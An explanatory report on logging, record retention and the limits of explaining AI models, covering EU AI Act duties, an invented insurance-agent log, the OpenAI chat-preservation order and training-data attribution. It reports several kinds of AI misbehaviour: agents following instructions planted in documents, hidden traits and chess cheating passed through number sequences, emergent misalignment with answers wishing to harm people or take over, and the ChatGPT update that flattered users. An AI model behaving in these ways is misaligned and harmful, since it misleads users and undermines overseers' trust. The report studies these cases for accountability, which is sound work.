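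Article 12 lists the events to record only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces against a database. These systems must record at least when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result.

None of the purposes in Article 12 mentions the person affected by a decision. A provider of a credit tool could therefore argue that it only needs to log times, version numbers, ratings and errors, not the model's input text. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide from the appliedAI Institute, describes logs as a way to help engineers identify the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, which suggests keeping fuller logs.

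Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These rules are in *Article 19*, as published by activeMind.legal, and in paragraph 6 of *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission. Banks and insurers covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires, so the period for the loan tool may well come from that law. In other sectors, someone who complains after eight months could find that nobody has a record of her case, even though the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years.

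If a high-risk system uses a language model over the internet, the company that runs the model may have the most detailed logs. But that company is often neither the provider nor the deployer of the system, and then Articles 19 and 26 do not require it to keep those logs.

### An agent handles an insurance claim

Logs matter more when a model takes many steps by itself. An AI agent is a system that works through a task in stages and uses tools such as databases. The European Commission explains that the AI Act's usual rules for AI systems apply to agents, because the Act does not treat them as a separate category.

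Suppose a man claims €6,200 from his health insurer for a knee operation. His policy excludes any condition treated in the two years before his cover began. The insurer's agent reads his file, finds an invoice for physiotherapy during that period, and recommends refusal. A claims handler approves the recommendation. To re-enact the case later, an investigator would need a log like this invented one:

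| Time | Event | What the log needs to contain |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The agent starts work | Claim number, exact model version, version of the agent's software, sampling settings |
| 09:14:02 | The model receives its instructions | Their full text |
| 09:14:06 | The agent looks up the policy | The query and the policy wording it returned |
| 09:14:15 | The agent opens the medical file | The full text of the physiotherapy invoice and a letter from the surgeon |
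| 09:14:21 | The agent requests the physiotherapist's notes | The request and the resulting error message |
| 09:14:40 | The model recommends refusal | The recommendation and any reasoning the model wrote |
| 10:31:05 | The handler opens the recommendation | Her name and the documents she opened |
| 10:31:43 | She approves it | Her decision, any changes she made, and her authority to decide |

The investigator can now establish what happened, in what order, and who approved the decision. The agent never obtained the physiotherapist's notes and carried on without them. The handler took 38 seconds and, if the log lists no documents, she opened none. That would help the man argue that the decision was effectively automated, which could bring it under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

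Companies may be most likely to leave out the items in the last two rows. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically cover technical events, such as inputs, outputs and errors, but that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove anyone oversaw a system. It recommends recording who the reviewer was, what she had the authority to decide, and what should have made her intervene.

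The log should also contain the full text of each document, because a file name would not reveal an instruction hidden inside it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent running on GPT-4, now an old model, followed such planted instructions about a quarter of the time. Newer models may resist them better, but an insurer receives documents from people who want money from it and so have a motive to plant instructions. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since a million claims would take up about half a terabyte if the agent read 200 pages of text for each.

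The log does not show why the model gave more weight to one invoice than to the letter in which the surgeon blamed a recent fall. It includes any reasoning the model wrote down, but that text may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation. An analyst can use the log to run the claim again without the invoice and see whether the recommendation changes.

The insurer might not have to keep this log under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify risk assessment and pricing in health insurance as high-risk, but not claims handling, even though a refusal can affect how much use a customer gets from his policy. If the insurer's agent is also intended to set premiums, the whole system becomes high-risk, according to the law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. An insurer that automates refusals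 still has a strong reason to keep a log, because the GDPR requires it to be able to explain the procedure it actually applied.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

Even with a perfect log, running the model again on the same input may produce a different recommendation. One cause is deliberate. The model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

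pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model is choosing the word that decides the claim, and the only realistic options are "refuse", with a score of 2, and "pay", with a score of 1. At T = 1, "refuse" has a probability of 73%, so about one replay in four would recommend payment. At T = 0.5, the probability of "refuse" rises to 88%. At T = 0, software by convention always picks the highest-scoring token. The log therefore needs to include the temperature. It should also include the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, if the service reveals it.

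Even with the temperature set to zero, the same prompt can produce different text, because computers round numbers and the order of a sum can affect the result. On a machine that keeps four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. The chips that run language models split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many other requests they are processing at the time. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. The chosen token then becomes part of the model's input, so the rest of the text may change too.

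Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a large open model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. After they rewrote the calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on how many requests were handled at once, all 1,000 texts were identical, though the model ran more slowly. An insurer that rents its model cannot make this change itself or log how busy the provider's chips were.

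Small differences also add up over a long task. If an agent takes 40 steps and each has a 99% chance of coming out the same, the chance that all 40 do is about 67%.

The model itself may also have changed, because developers retire old versions and may replace the model behind a service without renaming the service. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On the same questions about whether numbers are prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. An insurer can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed, dated version, if the provider offers one, but it usually cannot keep a copy to use after the provider withdraws that version.

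A replay therefore does not prove the log right or wrong, whether it recommends refusal or payment. The analyst should give the agent the stored results of its searches, since the live databases may have changed, and compare many runs with and without the invoice, as in the loan example. If the original model is no longer available, the results are evidence only about its replacement.

### How long to keep personal data

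The features that make a log useful to an investigator also put the claimant at risk. This log contains his medical history. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

The AI Act does not fully settle the conflict. Its six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" EU data protection law, provides otherwise, so a company could argue that the GDPR sometimes requires earlier deletion. More plausibly, the Act gives the company a legal reason to keep the log for six months, after which the company needs its own reason. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen treats the six months as a baseline for planning how long to keep data. The GDPR also lets an organisation refuse a request to erase data that it needs for a legal claim. That could justify keeping the log of a refused claim until the deadline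 for suing has passed, but keeping every customer's conversations in case one of them sues would be much harder to justify.

The insurer can reduce the risk by storing the medical documents separately, under stricter access controls, and logging only a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. An investigator can use the hash to check that a document is the one the agent read. But nobody can recover the document from its hash, so if the insurer deletes the medical file, it can no longer replay the case.

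An authority can also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets the AI Office require this if it needs the data to assess compliance. The power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A US court had already issued a much broader order of this kind against OpenAI.

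### The order to keep ChatGPT users' chats

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly because they say ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In January 2025 they told the court that OpenAI was deleting chats that could be evidence. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not committed to either.

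On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order applied even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, according to a statement by its chief operating officer (Lightcap, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, 2025). The order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also did not affect companies with "zero data retention" contracts, because OpenAI never stores their inputs and outputs, so these companies have to keep their own logs if they want them.

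OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of chats, so the deleted ones would add little, and that preserving them would be disproportionate to the needs of the case. Wang rejected these arguments for the time being in her order of 16 May 2025. She described a user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, then hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If many users did this, the remaining chats would be a biased sample. For example, suppose 1,000 of every million chats contain Times articles, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the others. About 0.06% of the remaining chats would contain Times articles, compared with 0.1% of the original chats. Nobody had shown that users behaved this way, but losing the deleted chats would make it impossible to rule out.

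OpenAI called the order to preserve user data "sweeping" and "unprecedented" in its formal objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), and said it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

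The two sides then agreed to end the duty to preserve new chats from 26 September 2025. By then, the US copyright case had overridden Europeans' requests to delete their chats for about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York made the agreement binding in October with its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still has to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to almost 90 web domains that the publishers chose, many of them news sites.

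The next dispute was over 20 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had picked them at random and was removing identifying details. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the chats. OpenAI argued that they were private and mostly irrelevant. A Times spokesperson replied, in Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, that nobody's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI was anonymising the chats and a court order protected them. That may be too confident, since a long conversation about someone's illness and job can identify them even without their name. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

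All of these chats predate the preservation order, so OpenAI had kept them for its own reasons. This supports University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger's criticism, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, that a company serious about privacy would not collect so much data. But many users want to be able to return to their old chats.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, all from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), she postponed a decision on the plaintiffs' request to penalise OpenAI. The publishers could not get this evidence by testing ChatGPT today, because the filter would block many of the outputs they seek.

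## Why a full training record would not explain the model

Suppose the developer of the bank's language model gave the applicant's lawyer a full training record, including every page the developer collected or discarded, the order in which the data was used in training, every setting and checkpoint, and every message in which engineers argued about a problem. With enough computing power, the lawyer's experts could repeat the training and get the same model, or nearly the same, since rounding can differ between runs. They would still not know why the model rates the applicant a poor risk.

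A complete training record should be more useful than that. How much more depends on whether the developer had reasons for its choices, whether anyone can trace an output to the data behind it, whether reading the data shows what a model will learn from it, and whether developers can predict the effects of their changes.

### Choices made by trial and error

Developers base many design choices on two common kinds of trial. In an ablation, they compare a model trained with a certain component to one trained without it. In a parameter sweep, they train a series of models that differ in one setting, such as the size of each adjustment. ("Parameter" in this term means a setting chosen by engineers, not one of the numbers inside the model.) Most of these trials use small models because full runs cost too much. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 1.2 ×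 10^20 operations, so a team could train 100,000 such models with the computation needed for the large model in the first section.

The quality cut-off of 0.7 for web pages might come from such a sweep. Suppose small models score 41.3, 41.9 and 41.6 on standard tests with cut-offs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 (these figures are invented). A full record would add only these scores. If two runs with identical settings usually differ by half a point, 0.7 may not be better than the other cut-offs.

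Researchers sometimes admit that they do not know why a design option works. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tested several ways for neurons to combine numbers, one of which became common in large language models. He offered no explanation for their success, attributing it to "divine benevolence".

Engineers often have a reason for trying a technique, but the technique may work for a different reason. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, a training technique, in 2015 and argued that it helps by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. Three years later, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that this had little to do with its success. If engineers had recorded their rationale for using it in 2015, they would have given a clear and sincere explanation that was probably wrong.

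Another gap arises when developers combine the changes that did best in testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to ChatGPT often includes many small changes that staff test separately and then combine. Testing 20 possible changes one at a time takes 20 runs and a baseline, but testing every combination would take 1,048,576 runs. The developer therefore understands the parts of the released combination separately, at best.

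AI agents that write the code and run the trials could make the record more complete, because their software can save every command and result. But the record could also contain fewer reasons for the choices made. An agent told to raise a score can try 1,000 variants where an engineer would have tried 20, without anyone considering why the best one scored highest. Its lead may also be due to chance. If the variants are all equally good and chance moves scores by a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best of 20 will score about 0.75 points above average, and the best of 1,000 about 1.3. Rerunning the best variant would show that its lead came from chance.

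The agent can also write a rationale for each choice, but that rationale may not match what determined the choice, for the same reasons as the model's paragraph about the applicant. People can do more of the reasoning themselves by designing the experiments. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers specified all the experiments and Claude models helped with mostly routine code.

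This part of the argument holds for technical settings but not for every choice. A developer that left medical records out of the data or bought a licence for a newspaper archive had a reason and could have written it down.

### Tracing an output to its training data

Perhaps the reasons for the rating lie in the data instead. The influence of a training example on an output is the change in that output if the developer had left the example out. Researchers usually measure the change in the loss:

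influence of z on z′ = L(z′, θ₋z) − L(z′, θ)

Here z is a training document and z′ is the output, such as the words "poor risk" after the loan file. The model's parameters are θ after normal training and θ₋z after training without z. If the result is positive, leaving out the document would have made the output less likely.

Calculating this exactly takes one retraining per document. If the 20 trillion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, that would mean 20 billion retrainings. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model:

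L(z′, θ₋z) − L(z′, θ) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, and ∇L(z) is a list of slopes that show how steeply the loss on z changes with each parameter. Combining the slopes for the document with those for the output measures whether the two would change the parameters in the same direction. H, the Hessian, is a table of how fast the slopes change as the parameters change. The formula uses the inverse of H because removing a document moves a parameter further where the loss curves only slightly than where it curves sharply.

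A model with a single parameter shows how the estimate works. Suppose the model predicts the same number of overdrawn days for everyone, and its loss is half the squared error. Training it on three people with 2, 4 and 12 overdrawn days sets the parameter to their average, 6. Leaving out the third person would lower the parameter to 3, a change of −3. The formula estimates the change as (6 − 12)/3 = −2, which is in the right direction but a third too small. With 1,000 people, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

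The formula assumes that training ended at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, as it does in this example. Developers usually stop training a large network before it reaches such a point, and in some directions the loss may be flat or curve downwards. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard repairs make the formula usable but move its estimate away from the effect of leaving an example out. That effect is unstable, because retraining with different random choices can also change the output. Leaving out one example at a time also misses the influence of groups. If 500 web pages claim that people who change jobs are bad borrowers, leaving out one of them may change almost nothing, even if the 500 together strongly affect the output.

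The other obstacle is the amount of storage and computing required. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the Hessian has 10^22 entries and would fill about 20 billion terabytes at two bytes each, so researchers use rough approximations. Even then, calculating the slopes for every training document takes about as much computing as the original training, so researchers often score only a sample of them.

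Sindlinger and colleagues tested three such substitutes on small models built like GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They trained each model on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained another without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If the second model failed a test that the first had passed, the removed sentences were presumably the source of the ability, so a good substitute should rank them near the top.

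| What the model had learned | Share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained it, at best |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", but not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions | 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", but not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a general collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But an ordinary keyword search scored 100% on that pattern, higher than all three methods. For facts in Wikipedia, about two thirds of the sentences ranked highest by one method mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

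Removing the relevant sentences often did not stop the model from producing the fact. For 601 facts that at least ten sentences in the general collection supported, the model's accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. The filters probably missed some wordings, and a model can also guess a fact from related ones. Either way, listing the documents that state a fact does not explain why a model produces it.

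Influence estimates carry some information. Dai and colleagues' *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) found that removing highly ranked sentences damaged a model's grammar more than removing the same number at random. Checking this by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the training texts had at most around 100 million tokens. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of changing the data.

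The choice of method matters too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and pick whichever supports their claim about the data. A publisher and a developer in a copyright case would both have a motive to do so. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) propose another method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train the finished model slightly towards and away from an output, then measure which training texts it predicts differently. They still describe finding the most influential data as "a fundamental open problem".

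### What a text match shows

Searching the training data for the same words that appear in a model's output takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose complete training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The largest model's training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace uses an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase much like a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest word-for-word matches with the model's answer and keeps those made of the rarest words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance. The main steps take about 4.5 seconds for a 458-token answer. The preference for rare words over long matches came from trial and error, as it gave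 more relevant documents in tests.

A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, which could matter a great deal to a newspaper that suspects copying. It also lets a reader check a claim. When an OLMo model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in several documents and gave the address of a web page. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as the cause of the output or as evidence that it is true. The model might have written the same sentence without training on any of them. If the bank's model wrote that "frequent overdrafts suggest poor financial control", a match in 400 web pages would show that the phrase is common, but not why the model applied it to her.

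Finding no match does not rule out a source either, because a model can paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which some names had been changed. OLMoTrace worked well on very short passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it performed much worse than a rival method, because each changed name broke a match.

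### Preferences that pass through numbers

Searching for words or relevant documents helps only if the data have a visible connection to the behaviour. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case with no such connection, which they called subliminal learning.

Researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. Software discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. The researchers then trained a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal. After this training, the student named the teacher's favourite more often when asked for its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but inconsistent in models whose parameters are public.

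Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used low-rank training (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on. Its size depends on a setting called the rank. A sweep over this setting gave these results for a teacher that loved wolves:

| Rank | Student's answers that mention wolves |
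|---|---|
| Before training | 8.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 64 | 46.3% |
| 256 | 22.0% |

The best rank for cats was 8, and Nief and colleagues have only a hypothesis about why the best rank differs between animals. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters instead of an add-on. It also depended on the default instruction that introduces the model as Qwen. When they removed this instruction during testing, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of one training method.

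A teacher can pass on more than a taste for wolves this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such questions, but never when the question contained a man's name or no name. In another test, they altered a teacher so that it cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers cheated no more than the original model, so training on numbers in general did not cause the increase.

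Dubiński and colleagues got these headline results by giving the student the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which contain much more information than the numbers alone. With only the numbers, passing on the French habit took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the habit reached at most 17%. A student built on a different original model from the teacher's didn't pick up the teacher's improved ability to count letters. Dubiński and colleagues present their work as proof that such transfer can happen, and do not claim to know how often it matters in commercial training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions evidence of transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

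A teacher model may pass on a preference without writing any of the training data. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), student models wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored the lists. The students picked up the judge's preference in 17 of the 48 settings, but the effect was tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%.

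*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the numbers inside the teacher in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the sequences it writes. As the student learns to imitate those sequences, it acquires much the same shift. Different models represent owls differently, so the same shift usually doesn't make another model love owls. Blank and colleagues added the shift for each animal directly to the original model, and could then predict fairly well which preferences would transfer. They needed access to the model's internals to do this, and nobody could have made the prediction by reading the sequences.

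Even knowing the teacher's preference may not be enough to explain the student's. In tests with 30 colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student's preference could shift more towards a related colour than towards the one the teacher preferred.

### Insecure code and its broad effects

In other cases, the data have an obvious meaning, but the model learns much more than that. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

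The original results depended heavily on the choice of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the results, but only 6% on the 48 they had chosen in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in controls trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. If so, the code alone did not determine what the model learned, and a reviewer who looked only for security flaws could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless educational one. However, the difference between those two datasets may be less clear than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which educational code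 also raised misalignment, and its own tests did not clearly separate the effects of the two datasets.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with other data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of wrong advice led to broad misalignment, but the matching sets of good advice did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another model.

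Later replications had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found it in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters.

Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's other models became misaligned with one random seed but not with another, even though the code examples and settings were otherwise the same. A full record would include the seed, but nobody could tell from the record which of the two runs would produce a misaligned model.

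### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

Researchers designed these experiments to produce strange results, but in April 2025 OpenAI produced one by accident in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

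OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for flattery, and the company gave more weight to the positive results.

OpenAI first said, on 29 April, that GPT-4o had become sycophantic because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, according to a forum post that reproduces the statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, the company gave a more complicated account. The update had combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept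 flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part".

OpenAI presumably had better records of this update than any regulator could hope for, but it did not expect the result and had not identified the cause with confidence a week later. Two points weaken the case as evidence that a full training record would not explain a model. Part of the failure was that nobody measured the behaviour, and a test for flattery might well have caught the problem before release. The company also had a short list of possible causes within days, because it knew what it had changed.

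### What investigators could still do with the records

A record that contains no explanation can still be the raw material for an experiment. Each of these cases gives an example.

The engineers chose the quality cut-off by comparing the test scores of three small models trained with different filters. If they kept the models, an investigator could give all three the same loan applications, some written in the applicant's dialect, and test whether stricter filters led to worse ratings. The result would be useful even though dialect played no part in the original choice.

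**The source of an output.** With the complete data, the developer could search for pages that call people with gaps between jobs bad borrowers, then train two small models, one with those pages and one without. Removing the whole group avoids the main weakness of estimating the influence of one page at a time. The experiment also tests whether a plausible explanation is right. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for text that activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many tales of villains and domination. But when they cleaned up such pages, turned them into answers and trained models on them, at most 4.6% of responses were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. They searched a substitute collection because the models' real training data were not public,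 and they lacked the resources to repeat the original training without the suspect pages.

**The number sequences.** The useful entries in the record are the name of the model that wrote the numbers, the original model behind it and the instructions it received. With these, a developer could train a second student on numbers from a neutral teacher and compare the two students, or compare the first student before and after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying hidden traits from the change in the student's parameters, without looking at the data, and cites other researchers who recovered a trait from the data.

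Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code and tested each checkpoint saved during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found a "toxic persona" feature that largely controlled the misalignment. They also removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code by training it on 200 harmless examples. Neither remedy required a full explanation of why insecure code causes misalignment.

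OpenAI was able to undo the ChatGPT update because it had kept the old version. To find out what caused the flattery, it could train a version with every combination of the three changes it named. That would take eight runs of the later stages of training, without repeating the far more expensive pretraining. It could also run a new test for flattery on every earlier version it had saved, to find out whether the problem began before April.

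Such experiments show that a change in the data or settings made a difference, and roughly how large it was, but not how the change produced that difference. Results from a smaller copy may also not hold for the model in dispute. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, no model below 200 billion parameters became misaligned consistently, so an investigator who tried the insecure code on a model with 8 billion parameters could easily have concluded that the code was safe to train on.

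## Reconstructing a model's development after the fact, and what it costs

These experiments depend on records, but developers built many models before any law required them to keep records. If the development record is incomplete, someone has to work out afterwards what the developer did. Providers of legacy models (those placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025) face this task now, because they must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2027.

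### What the EU accepts for legacy models

The AI Act gives these providers more time but no exceptions. Article 111 requires them to take the necessary steps to comply by the deadline. The exceptions come from two documents that the Commission published in July 2025.

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do not require a provider to retrain a legacy model, or make it unlearn anything, to correct past actions that the provider can no longer redo. Unlearning means changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The Commission's notice on the public summary of training content also lets a provider leave gaps in the summary if it has made its "best efforts" and the information is unavailable or so hard to retrieve that the burden would be disproportionate. The provider must "clearly state and justify" those gaps in the summary.

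These are three different reasons for falling short, and each needs different evidence. The examples in this table are invented.

| Reason | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider cannot redo a past action | In 2023, its crawler ignored a newspaper's request not to use its articles for AI training | The dates of the crawl and the training run, the crawler's settings, and an account of what a correction would involve |
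| The information is not available | Staff deleted the list of scraped websites | The deletion record or storage policy, the places searched, and the people asked |
| Retrieval would be a disproportionate burden | The pages survive, but nobody ever counted them by website | A costed estimate, a trial on a small part of the data, and a reason why a rough answer would not do |

A provider's inability to redo its crawl excuses it from doing so, but not from describing the crawl, which it can still do. Nor does that inability make the crawl lawful, a question the notice leaves to copyright and data protection law.

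A provider cannot directly prove that information no longer exists anywhere in the company, so the best evidence is a thorough search that found nothing and an explanation of how the information was lost. The date of the loss should matter too, although neither document addresses gaps that a provider created itself. A provider that deleted its list in 2022 to free up storage has a good case that it made best efforts, but one that deleted it in September 2025, after the duty to publish a summary had begun, would struggle to claim this.

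The burden of retrieval is harder to judge, because the notice does not specify what to weigh it against. The European Commission's answers to questions about the template repeat the test without defining it. It seems natural to compare the burden with the provider's resources and the value of the information to people such as copyright holders. Suppose a provider still has 500 terabytes of scraped pages. Software that reads two gigabytes a second could process them in about 69 hours and count the text from each website. A large company could hardly call that disproportionate. Asking people to identify the copyright owner of every page would be much more burdensome, but the template does not require it.

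A provider can also fill some gaps with a calculation. The template asks only for a broad range for the amount of text. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the first section, the provider could divide the training compute by six operations per parameter:

1.2 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^13 tokens

That is 20 trillion tokens, so the provider could tick "more than 10 trillion" unless the training run repeated much of the data. For public datasets, the provider can even enter "not known" as the date of collection in the template.

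The allowance for gaps has two weaknesses. First, it rests on the European Commission's reading of the law, and the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Second, the notice covers only the public summary and has no matching allowance for the confidential file, which must include the rationale for key design choices. A provider that can no longer give its reasons should presumably say so there too, since an invented reason could mislead the regulator.

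Gaps in an old model's summary can also affect newer versions of the model. Under the notice, a provider that releases several versions of a model already on the market may describe only the data added for each version and link to the original model's summary. If the original is a legacy model, its summary may not exist until August 2027, and may have gaps even then.

### Recovering the training data

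The settings file and training code usually name the datasets used in a run. The provider can normally download the same Common Crawl pages again if it knows which dated version it used. Contracts and invoices identify licensed collections. For pages the provider scraped itself, the crawler's logs may list the addresses, and the publishers' server logs may show when the crawler visited.

A list of web addresses is a poor substitute for saved copies of the pages. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Other pages are still at the same address, but their text has changed.

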